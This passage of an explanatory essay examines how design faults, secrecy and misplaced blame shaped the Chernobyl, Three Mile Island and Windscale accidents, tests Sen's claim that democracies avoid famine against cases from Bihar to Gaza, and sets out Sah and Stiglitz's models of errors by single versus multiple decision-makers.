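In late 1983, engineers starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor took measurements and found that its emergency shutdown system could briefly increase the power. Engineers at Ignalina, a new plant in Lithuania, found the same fault at about the same time. The designers promised to correct it, but had not done so when the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The operators on duty did not know that the shutdown button could be dangerous.

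*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of who knew what about the reactor's defects. It was published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that works on nuclear safety. The report contains the conclusions of the agency's advisers and those of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

### Steam, graphite and control rods

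Chernobyl used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor in which water flows past uranium fuel in tubes set in a block of graphite. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. The graphite slows these neutrons, which makes them more likely to split nuclei, and the water absorbs some of them. If the water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so more nuclei split, the power rises and more water boils. Most Western reactors use water instead of graphite to slow the neutrons, so boiling tends to reduce the power.

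Physicists describe the growth of a chain reaction by its reactivity, ρ:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The power is steady when the reactivity, ρ, is zero. A small share of the neutrons, β, appear only after a delay, which normally keeps any rise in power slow enough to control. If ρ exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Losing all the cooling water would have raised ρ in an RBMK with partly used fuel by four to five times β.

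Operators limit a reactor's power with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the space the absorber had left. When operators fully withdrew a rod, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came down again, the graphite first pushed out the water at the bottom. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power there could rise before the absorber arrived. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so pushing out the water took about three seconds.

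The danger depended on how many rods were already in the core. Engineers expressed this as a rod margin, counting partly inserted rods as fractions. Calculations after the accident showed that the shutdown system reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of 30, but increased it for the first eight seconds with a margin of 7.

### The night of the accident

The operators were testing a safety measure that was meant to use a still-spinning turbine to power the cooling pumps briefly if the plant lost its outside electricity supply. The fourth reactor had gone into service in December 1983 without passing this test, and attempts at the plant in earlier years had been inconclusive.

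| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 14:00 | Kyiv's grid controller asks for more electricity, which delays the test by about nine hours |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 megawatts to 30 as operators switch control systems |
| By 01:03 | Operators pull out rods to raise the power, but reach only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 |
| 01:22:30 | The rod margin is 8, but nobody in the control room has this figure |
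| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight pumps start to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An engineer presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that the power is rising rapidly |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates that a fuel tube has burst |

The operators had to pull out so many rods because xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the chain reaction, was building up in the core. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the engineer pressed the button, since the instruments showed nothing that called for it. In one calculation, the power after six and a half seconds was 31 times its starting level, about twice the reactor's normal maximum. With a slightly different starting pattern of power in the core, it was 64 times the starting level.

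The reactor's enclosure could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the remaining tubes and jamming the control rods halfway down. The IAEA's advisers were less certain than the Soviet commission about how the power surge began. The slowing pumps may have contributed, and the advisers called the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

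### Warnings before 1986

On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube failed in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, and the reactor released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in May 1976 a commission set up by the ministry that had designed the reactor asked for more work on how steam affected reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, called for a faster shutdown system. The ministry did not provide one, and nobody told those running the other RBMKs what had really caused the accident. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, two Ukrainian historians, regard the accident as a precursor to Chernobyl. Digges, in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant*, reports that its details remain classified.

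By 1980 the designers had measurements from working reactors showing how strongly steam increased reactivity, and a study warning that this effect grew as the rod margin fell. After startup tests in late 1983, the Kurchatov Institute wrote on 23 December that a shutdown at reduced power might increase reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It recommended redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely.

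In February 1984 the design institute wrote to all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn control rods to 150 of the 211. Operators would have to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Even with this limit, the rod margin could have fallen to only 3 to 5 rods. The limit never entered the operating instructions, and according to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

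The 1975 accident was therefore a case of secrecy, but the rod fault was closer to neglect. The designers had circulated a warning about the fault, but it did not convey how serious the fault was. They may not have known, because they had not calculated what it could do at low power.

The KGB, the Soviet security police, was meanwhile warning about faulty construction at Chernobyl. In 1973 its head in the Kyiv region, Fesenko, told the regional party secretary that builders there were breaking technical standards (*Memo Report from the Head of the KGB Administration*, 1973). Euromaidan Press (2021) describes a seven-page list of building faults from late 1978. In February 1979 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, wrote to the party's Central Committee about the second reactor's building. The KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979) reported that pillars stood up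 to 100 millimetres out of line and that such faults could lead to accidents.

The Soviet leadership thus had a source of bad news that Mao lacked, and Andropov's letter may have had some effect. A ministry paper filed with the KGB's *Construction Flaws* (1979) records that a deputy minister led an inspection two weeks later, although it was of the first reactor and the crooked pillars were in the second reactor's building. Those pillars did not cause the destruction of the fourth reactor. An informer can report a badly poured floor without knowing any physics, but only specialists could see the fault in the control rods, and most of them worked for the organisations responsible for it.

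### Designers, operators and regulators

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made nuclear weapons, was responsible for the RBMK's design and fuel. A separate power ministry ran Chernobyl. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the design ministry, so an official who rejected the reactor would have been rejecting his own employer's work.

Soviet safety rules required reactors to have a shutdown system that ended the chain reaction quickly and reliably. Designers had to list every departure from the rules and get it authorised. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed no departures, and the regulators approved the plans in 1975. Because the reactors officially complied with the rules, nobody wrote instructions to compensate for their defects.

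The operators were required to shut the reactor down immediately if the rod margin fell to 15. They broke this rule for several hours on the morning of 25 April and again that night. But their instructions treated the margin as a means of spreading power evenly through the core, and did not mention that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low.

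Shteynberg's commission thought that an emergency shutdown at any time from about half past midnight would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. An operator who noticed the low margin at one o'clock and shut the reactor down, as the instructions required, could therefore have caused the same accident.

### How the operators got the blame

On 1 May 1986 Valentin Volkov, who studied RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design, not its operators, had caused the accident. On 9 May he sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. The institute had been the scientific manager of the RBMK project, yet Aleksandrov chaired the two council meetings in June that blamed the operators.

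The Soviet government told the IAEA on 9 May that it was willing to share information. In August its experts told a meeting in Vienna that the cause was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. They did not mention the rod fault. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and agreed the text of the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) with the Soviet team. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen repeated the story to reassure people that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison.

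The Soviet account of the accident began to lose credibility when analysts abroad, whom no Soviet ministry could overrule, tried to reproduce the power surge. The figures presented in Vienna did not produce a large enough explosion, so the analysts looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had revised most of the charges against the operators.

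| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts was forbidden | No such rule existed |
| Switching off emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| Operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
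| Too few rods were in the core | True, and more dangerous than the advisers had realised |

The advisers still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". When the operators could not reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping it, and they left almost all the control rods too far out to take effect quickly. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov complained that the revised report still contained errors about how the water had boiled.

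The Soviet repairs support the revised account, because they would have been unnecessary if careless operators had been the only problem. Less than six weeks after the accident, the designers announced that operators would keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed almost all of the water below the graphite. They also doubled the minimum rod margin to 30.

Later, engineers replaced the rods, added fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam, and put a display of the rod margin in the control room. They also installed 24 fast rods that could enter the core in 2.5 seconds instead of 18. Shteynberg's commission noted that engineers had proposed several of these changes before the accident.

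### Telling the public

The authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the plant's town of nearly 50,000 people, about 36 hours after the explosion. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening the authorities first told the rest of the country about the accident, in a statement a few sentences long on Soviet television. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, and Gorbachev did not speak to the country about the accident until 14 May.

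The first days after the accident mattered most for children, because half of the radioactive iodine decays every eight days. Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass the iodine into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink it. Poland, also a one-party state, began giving children protective doses of ordinary iodine on 29 April and reached about ten million of them. So a communist government could warn its people quickly, although it was easier for Poland to acknowledge a Soviet accident than it would have been to admit to one of its own.

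### Three Mile Island and Windscale

American companies also failed to pass on a warning. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Records of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, show that the reactor lost more than half its pressure in 21 minutes. It was running at only 9.5 percent of full power and was not damaged.

A senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions for such an event. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote that the warning "fell between the cracks". Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and the company had not told its customers. An engineer at a public power company raised a similar concern in April 1978 and waited nine months for an answer.

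On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the internal warning, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. As at Chernobyl, the manufacturer knew about a fault that the operators did not know about. Elections, courts and a free press had not made the company share what it knew, and the commission found similar failures of communication inside the NRC.

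The two countries differed more in how they investigated the accidents. The American commission published its findings in seven months and criticised the manufacturer, the plant's owners and the regulator. Shteynberg's commission did not begin work until 1990, when the Soviet Union was close to collapse. Three Mile Island also released very little radiation, largely because it had a strong containment building. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had only partial containment, though Shteynberg's commission doubted that there had been enough research to say how much full containment would have helped.

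Britain was more secretive. On 10 October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactor, appointed a committee under the physicist William Penney, which reported within sixteen days of the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information", but he offered a less technical version of the report (Hansard 1957). The full text stayed secret until January 1988, according to the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. When a member of Parliament asked for it less than two weeks after Chernobyl, the government referred him to the papers of 1957 and 1958 (Hansard 1986).

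A minister said that the 1988 release contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects (Hansard (1988)). Another argued the next year that Britain had not concealed the fire, since the government published four papers on it within a year (Hansard (1989)). This defence is partly fair, because the authorities had announced the fire and stopped sales of local milk within days. But *No stranger to fall-out*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the historian Lorna Arnold concluded that the fire was "an accident waiting to happen" and that the government had unjustly blamed the staff. The Soviet government blamed Chernobyl's operators in much the same way.

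Unchecked rule helps explain why nobody outside the responsible ministries could force the designers to act on a known fault, and why the false account lasted so long. It is a poor explanation for why the designers ignored the fault, since complex industries also ignore known faults under elected governments, and military programmes are secretive almost everywhere. Britain had also let its atomic authority supervise itself, but it created a separate inspectorate after Windscale, and in 1975 the United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. An independent Soviet regulator might have missed the warning of December 1983, as the NRC missed the lesson of Davis-Besse. But if it had understood the warning, it could have ordered every plant to keep its rods 1.2 metres inside the core, without waiting for new equipment.

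## Sen's argument that democracies do not have famines

Elections and a free press did not prevent the accidents at Windscale and Three Mile Island, but the Indian economist Amartya Sen argues that they do prevent famines. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he writes that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy", whether rich or poor. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) makes the narrower claim that no "substantial" famine has occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. The qualifications matter because most of the supposed counterexamples meet only some of these conditions.

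### Information and a reason to act

Sen argues that democracy protects people from famine in two ways. Journalists and opposition politicians report hunger that officials would rather hide, and Sen calls them "the best early-warning system" a country threatened by famine can have. Elections give the government a selfish reason to respond, because voters can remove it if it lets people starve. A superintelligent ruler might gather the information for itself, but it would still lack the pressure of elections.

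Sen mainly contrasts India with China. He argues that China's policies went uncorrected for three years because it had no opposition parties, free press or multiparty elections. The false harvest reports support the part of his argument about information.

Mao later conceded something similar at a party conference in January 1962. "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below," he said in his *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (1978). He compared leaders without honest reports to a factory without raw materials. He also complained that many districts never heard that he had admitted his own mistakes the previous June, although he had asked officials to pass this on.

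Mao, however, wanted the information that a democracy provides without the risk of losing power. He used "democracy" to mean free discussion under a party that nobody could vote out, along with continued dictatorship over "the enemies of the people".

Sen also thinks famines are easy to prevent. *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel, 2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives the arithmetic. A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of the population, and the poorest tenth may consume only 3 percent of national income. Replacing half of that consumption would cost 1.5 percent of national income, which almost any government could afford. Sen favours paying people to work on public projects, because famine victims often lack the money to buy food that is on sale nearby.

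This arithmetic does not fit China in 1960, where most people were peasants and the famine reached much of the countryside. But the government could have saved many peasants with little sacrifice by taking less grain from them.

### India before and after independence

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people under British rule. Sen, who saw the famine as a child, says that famines disappeared suddenly once India had a multiparty democracy and a free press. He also compares four African countries between 1979 and 1984. Sudan and Ethiopia had famines although their food production fell by only 11 or 12 percent, while Botswana and Zimbabwe had none despite falls of 17 and 38 percent.

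The change in India was less sudden than Sen suggests. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine researcher Alex de Waal, lists an Indian famine that killed a million people between 1899 and 1901, a smaller one in 1906, and then none for 37 years under British rule, until 1943.

One likely reason is the Famine Codes, which the colonial government introduced in the 1880s. They told officials how to recognise a famine and how to respond. Officials had to give free food to people who could not work and offer everyone else hard manual work at a subsistence wage, on the assumption that only people in real need would accept it.

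In 1943 the authorities chose not to declare a famine in Bengal, so relief under the Famine Codes did not begin. The Codes set out how officials should respond but could not force them to start. After independence, opposition parties and newspapers put pressure on governments to act. During the drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government employed millions of people on public works. Democracy probably helped by making governments use a relief system that already existed.

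### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

Critics say that India did have a famine after independence, in the northern state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) judges the case by Sen's own descriptions of famine as a sudden collapse in food consumption that affects some groups much more than others. After a drought, nine of Bihar's 17 districts produced less than half their normal output. One survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Another found an average of 1,450 in the worst areas, where farm labourers got 1,210 and farmers got 1,840.

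The number of deaths is much less certain. Official records show 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that would be roughly 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second. But many deaths in Bihar went unrecorded. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) cites demographers who think the records can neither prove nor rule out a large number of famine deaths. Infant deaths rose more in the districts with the worst drought, which suggests that hunger killed at least some people.

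The election of February 1967 first delayed the response in Bihar and then sped it up. The Congress party ran both the state and the national government. The national government at first played down the crisis, and the state government refused to declare a famine before the vote. Congress lost the state election, and the new state government declared a famine on 20 April. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, half of what it had requested, and most of this came from the United States.

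Malawi had held two multiparty elections before its food crisis of 2002. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) describes how floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by about 30 percent. Maize normally supplied more than 60 percent of people's calories. Estimates of deaths range from 300 to 85,000. The highest estimates come from surveys that asked villagers to report deaths from hunger and then scaled up the answers to the whole country. These estimates may include people who would have died anyway. In some of the worst-hit communities, UN agencies found 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day, about three times the normal rate.

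Foreign observers had judged Malawi's 1999 election substantially free and fair, and turnout was 94 percent. Private newspapers criticised the government, though state radio reached far more people and gave the opposition little airtime. Rubin concludes that Malawi was democratic enough to test Sen's claim, and that food was high on the political agenda. He blames the famine on a weak government that depended on foreign aid while its relations with donors were worsening. If he is right, Malawi's leaders may have had an electoral incentive to act but not the means to do so.

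In Niger in 2005, the government was more clearly at fault. President Mamadou Tandja, who had won re-election the year before, denied that there was a famine and said his people looked well fed. Rubin argues in *The Niger Famine* that unfavourable prices caused the crisis, not a collapse in food production. Suppose a herder can normally exchange a goat for 100 kilograms of millet. If the price of goats falls by a third and the price of millet rises by half, the same goat buys only 44 kilograms, and the herder can starve even though the market is full of grain.

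*Olivier Rubin refutes the merits of democracy in famine protection* (Kofmel, 2009) quotes Rubin's argument that elected politicians may trade relief for votes, send money to favoured districts or waste time blaming each other, and that an authoritarian government could mobilise resources faster. Some authoritarian governments have done so. But Stalin and Mao also had the power to move grain quickly, and for months they used it to take food from starving people.

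### When doing nothing costs fewer votes

Plümper and Neumayer explain why even an elected government might choose to let people starve. Relief costs money or raises food prices, so it can anger people who have enough to eat. A government that cares only about staying in power will compare the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing. A simplified version of their model is:

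support lost by doing nothing = a × v + (1 − a) × s

support lost by acting = (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of voters the famine affects, and v is the proportion of them who would desert a government that did nothing. Among the other voters, s is the proportion who would desert that government out of sympathy for the victims, and c is the proportion who would desert a government that provided relief, because of the cost.

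Suppose v is 80 percent, s is 3 percent and c is 8 percent. If the famine affects 5 percent of voters, the government loses 6.9 percent of the electorate by doing nothing and 7.6 percent by sending relief, so it does nothing. If the famine affects 10 percent, the government loses 10.7 percent by doing nothing and 7.2 percent by sending relief, so it sends relief. Foreign food aid makes relief cheaper for voters at home. If aid reduced c to 2 percent, the government would send relief in both cases.

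An autocrat faces a similar choice but needs the support of far fewer people. He can compensate members of the elite who lose money in the famine and let everyone else go hungry.

Plümper and Neumayer tested their model with data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. The data include 35 famines with recorded deaths, 23 of which killed fewer than 1,000 people. Nine of the 35, or about a quarter, happened in democracies, which made up slightly less than a third of the countries. Democracies therefore had deadly famines almost as often as other countries did.

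Those famines killed fewer people on average, about 43,000 compared with 82,000 in autocracies. But the difference depends on how the researchers classified Bangladesh, where a famine killed an estimated 1.5 million people in 1974. They counted it as an autocracy, although its government had won an election the year before. If they had counted it as a democracy, the averages would have been about 189,000 deaths in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies.

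Their main analysis controls for income, population, civil war and the number of people affected. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights lowers the predicted number of deaths by about 54 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 25 to 70 percent. Food aid also saved more lives in democracies. These results support Sen's view that democracy protects people, but the model also predicts many deaths in democracies that receive no aid.

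Data on 102 low- and middle-income countries from 1972 to 2006 also link political rights to fewer famine deaths. In the later years of that period, countries with less corruption and more effective governments had fewer famine deaths, whether or not they were democracies. This fits the case of Malawi, whose government was probably unable to respond.

### Could anything refute the claim?

Sen's defenders can answer each counterexample by saying either that it was not a real famine or that the country was not a functioning democracy.

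| Case | Estimated deaths | Government | Possible defence of Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, 1966 to 1967 | Very uncertain, perhaps over 200,000 | Elected, with a free press | Deaths are unproven |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1.5 million | Elected in 1973, then increasingly authoritarian | It was not a functioning democracy |
| Southern Sudan, 1988 | 250,000 | Elected, with a fairly free press | The victims had little representation |
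| Malawi, 2002 | 300 to 85,000 | Elected, with a fairly free press | It was not a substantial famine |
| Niger, 2005 | Disputed | Elected | It was not a substantial famine |

Some of these defences are reasonable. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, says that public action, markets and food aid tend to limit deaths in crises such as those in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005. But if any famine is taken as proof that a democracy was not functioning, no event could refute Sen's claim. Daniel suspects that it was built to have no counterexamples. He points out that Sen listed Zimbabwe as a functioning democracy, though Robert Mugabe had ruled there since 1980 and had already begun seizing farms.

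Researchers can test the claim if they define famine and democracy before they look at the cases. The World Peace Foundation comes close to this by comparing death tolls with an index of freedom of expression that runs from 0 to 1. Among the countries it examines that scored at least 0.5, only southern Sudan's famine killed 100,000 people or more. In its wider set of cases, nearly all of the few famines in countries with above-average freedom of expression struck very weak states or minorities the government was targeting.

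On this evidence, Sen's claim has exceptions, but large famines seem to be rare where people can speak freely. The graphs do not adjust for war or poverty, which often go with censorship and can cause famine themselves.

A cut-off of 100,000 deaths also has a drawback, because a famine that kills 90,000 people would count as a success. The IPC, a system that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations use to classify hunger, uses a death rate instead of a total. Its criteria for famine are that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger alone or combined with disease. The communities that UN agencies surveyed in Malawi were just below that death rate.

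Sen's argument allows that some undemocratic governments avoid famine. Kenya did so for decades, mostly without democracy. In *amartya sen on china and india* (2013), he says that South Korea and Taiwan were lucky to have authoritarian governments that made smart decisions, and that North Korea was not. In his view, democracy makes good government depend less on luck.

### Ordinary deaths in India and China

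Sen has also stressed that avoiding famine is a low standard. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared normal death rates in the mid-1980s, which were about 12 per thousand people a year in India and 7 in China. India had 781 million people, so the difference amounted to:

(0.012 − 0.007) × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million extra deaths a year

At that rate, if China's famine killed 30 million people, India lost about as many every eight years. The economist Utsa Patnaik, in *Republic Hunger*, criticises Sen for repeating the 30 million figure without questioning it. Across the full range of estimates, India would take about four to twelve years to match the famine's toll. The comparison is rough, because death rates also depend on a population's age, but life expectancy shows a similar gap.

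China's advantage came largely from basic health care and schooling, much of which Mao's government had provided. The same unchecked government that caused the famine also reduced ordinary deaths faster than India's elected governments did.

India's free press and elections put less pressure on governments to reduce deaths from chronic hunger than to prevent famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen observes that hunger which stays the same from year to year gives journalists nothing new to report. They can photograph a sudden famine, say when it began and name a minister responsible, whereas undernourished children die one at a time, often of diseases such as diarrhoea. People are also less likely to demand action over a death rate they consider normal. Hickel reports in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* that India's average death rate from 1921 to 1950 was higher than China's during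 the famine of 1959 to 1961.

Elected governments can reduce deaths outside famines if they make it a priority. In The New York Review of Books in the early 1980s, Sen noted that life expectancy in India had risen from 33 to 52 years, but that China and Sri Lanka had done much better. Sri Lanka had held competitive elections since independence. In the Indian state of Kerala, where governments redistributed land and promoted education, women could expect to live about 68 years in 1981, compared with 52 in India as a whole.

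Recent evidence from Africa is also more favourable to democracy. PoliSciData summarises a 2026 article by Ho, Mabeu and Pongou, who compared children within the same families between 1960 and 2016. They found that democratisation improved infants' health, especially that of vulnerable infants.

Democracy therefore seems to protect people most reliably from harm that is sudden, visible and easy to blame on the government. Damage that builds up slowly, like the drying of the Aral Sea, might get much less attention even where people can vote.

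### People who could not vote the government out

Britain was a democracy in 1943, but the people starving in Bengal had little power over its government. Most adults in Bengal could not vote for its elected provincial ministry, which the British governor and viceroy could overrule. The authorities gave priority to feeding Calcutta, which was important to the war effort. Starving villagers walked there and died in the streets, some of them outside restaurants. London approved only part of the grain imports that officials in India requested.

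Publicity did eventually help. In August 1943 The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying. That autumn, when people had already been starving for months, a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, ordered the army to help distribute food.

The Bengal famine does not contradict Sen's claim, because he limits it to independent countries and mentions famines under "alien rule" separately. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) finds that the government also denied the victims the vote and a free press in each of its four modern cases, which include North Korea, Zimbabwe and Venezuela. But people went hungry in all of these cases, so the cases cannot show how often governments feed people who have no vote.

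Southern Sudan in the late 1980s shows that a country can hold elections and still exclude the people most at risk of famine. The civil war kept much of the south from voting in 1986, and Myhrvold-Hanssen adds that the press largely ignored southerners. In Plümper and Neumayer's model, a government at war with a starving region may even gain support by withholding relief.

Sudan has since had another famine, this time without an elected government. Civil war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. On 1 August 2024 the IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, concluded there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur. In December the IPC reported famine in two more camps and in the western Nuba Mountains. In November 2025 it added the cities of El Fasher, which the Rapid Support Forces had besieged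 for more than a year, and Kadugli. The army-led government rejected the IPC's findings as unreliable and suspended its cooperation. Each side blamed the other for blocking aid.

Gaza is a harder case for Sen because Israel, which controls most of what enters the territory, has competitive elections and newspapers that criticise the government. Israel let in no supplies from 2 March to 19 May 2025, during its war with Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. On 22 August the committee concluded that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The IPC estimated that more than half a million people across the territory faced catastrophic hunger.

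Israel's government denied that there was a famine, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the report an "outright lie". He said Israel had let in two million tonnes of aid since the war began and that Hamas had stolen aid. Hamas denied stealing aid and accused Israel of using starvation as a weapon. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, said Israeli obstruction had left food piling up at the border.

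Israeli officials also said the IPC had lowered its standard. The committee had identified malnourished children by measuring their arms, and the threshold for that method is 15 percent of children instead of 30. The IPC replied that its rules already allowed this. The committee had also inferred the death rate, because it thought records in Gaza missed many deaths. In December 2025, two months after a ceasefire, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

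If the committee was right, the famine does not strictly contradict Sen, because it happened outside Israel's democracy. People in Gaza could not vote in Israeli elections, and Hamas had held no parliamentary election since 2006. Israeli voters could have punished their government for the hunger, but many were more concerned about security and the hostages Hamas held. When Netanyahu announced in May 2025 that some food would enter Gaza again, he described pressure from allies whose support his government needed. He said friendly American senators had told him they could not support Israel if there were images of mass hunger.

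## Whether one decision-maker errs more than many

Researchers could test Sen's claim because they had data on countries that avoided famine as well as countries that suffered it. Most of the other disasters have no such comparison group, since the decisions behind them are remembered only because they went badly.

Suppose 70 out of 100 countries have unchecked rulers, and every country has the same 5 percent chance of a policy disaster each decade. On average, there will be five disasters a decade, 3.5 of them under unchecked rulers. A historian who looked only at the disasters would find that about 70 percent happened under unchecked rulers, even though unchecked rule had no effect on the risk.

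Admirers of strong leaders often make the same mistake in reverse, citing South Korea and Singapore to show that poor countries need centralised authority. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, observes that most developing countries had centralised authority in the preceding four decades, usually under a dictator, and that all but a handful did poorly.

Unchecked rulers may make more mistakes than other governments, or about as many but larger ones. Alternatively, their results may just vary more, with great successes as well as catastrophes.

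### Adding a second judge

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz modelled organisations as groups of fallible people who approve or reject projects. One person approves a good project with probability p and a bad one with probability q. A second person can either hold a veto, so that both must approve a project, or give rejected projects a second chance, so that one approval is enough.

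Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.3, and half of 100 proposals are good. Each good project gains 1 million roubles. The last two columns give the total gain in millions of roubles, first if each bad project loses half a million and then if each loses 2 million.

| Who must approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Gain if bad projects lose 0.5 | Gain if bad projects lose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
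| One person | p = 80% | q = 30% | 32.5 | 10 |
| Both of two people | p² = 64% | q² = 9% | 29.8 | 23 |
| Either of two people | 1 − (1 − p)² = 96% | 1 − (1 − q)² = 51% | 35.3 | −3 |

Giving a second person a veto cuts bad approvals from 30 percent to 9 percent, but it also blocks more good projects. The veto is worthwhile when bad approvals would do serious harm. It is better to let either person approve a project when mistakes would do little harm.

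The lone decision-maker comes second in both columns, and would with almost any numbers. The approval rates with a veto and with a second chance always average to one person's rates, so one of the two arrangements must do at least as well as one person alone. This comparison leaves out the second person's salary and the time the extra review takes.

Someone needed the power to veto the order to kill every sparrow in China. Soviet plant breeders needed a second chance when Lysenko turned them down, but they had almost nowhere else to go.

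The figures also assume that the two people err independently. If the second is frightened and half the time copies the first, about 20 percent of bad projects get past the veto instead of 9 percent. A committee of Mao's colleagues could therefore add very little protection.

Vetoes can also prolong a disaster by blocking the remedy. If each decision-maker independently approves a good famine relief plan 80 percent of the time, requiring two approvals lowers the plan's chance of going ahead from 80 percent to 64 percent.

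### Letting one person choose all the others

A ruler also appoints people. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) compared organisations in which one boss fills every post with organisations in which managers choose their own successors. Good managers are better at choosing good successors, but nobody chooses perfectly.

Suppose a good manager picks a good successor 80 percent of the time and a bad manager does so 40 percent of the time. In the long run, the share of good managers settles at:

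0.4 / (1 − 0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3

This share is the same however the organisation divides the power to appoint, but the spread around it is not. For ten posts, the model gives these results:

| | Each manager chooses one successor | One boss chooses all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of good managers | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Chance of nine or ten good managers | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of three or fewer | 2% | 13% |

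A good boss tends to fill the whole organisation with good people, and a bad one can ruin it, so the quality of managers varies more when one person chooses them all than when many people do. This greater variation lowers average output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it if each adds more.

Sah gives a reason to expect wider variation in performance to harm countries. If a country's wealth and institutions fall below some threshold, it may perform badly for years, so one bad dictator can undo the work of several good ones.

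Sah sees two problems with relying on careful selection of rulers, such as the exams imperial China gave candidates for its small, powerful bureaucracy for some two thousand years. Candidates learn to pass the test, and nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need later. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with those abilities.

Even if Mao's officials had neither feared nor flattered him and had reported every harvest honestly, China's fortunes would still have depended heavily on his judgement.

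### Growth after a leader dies

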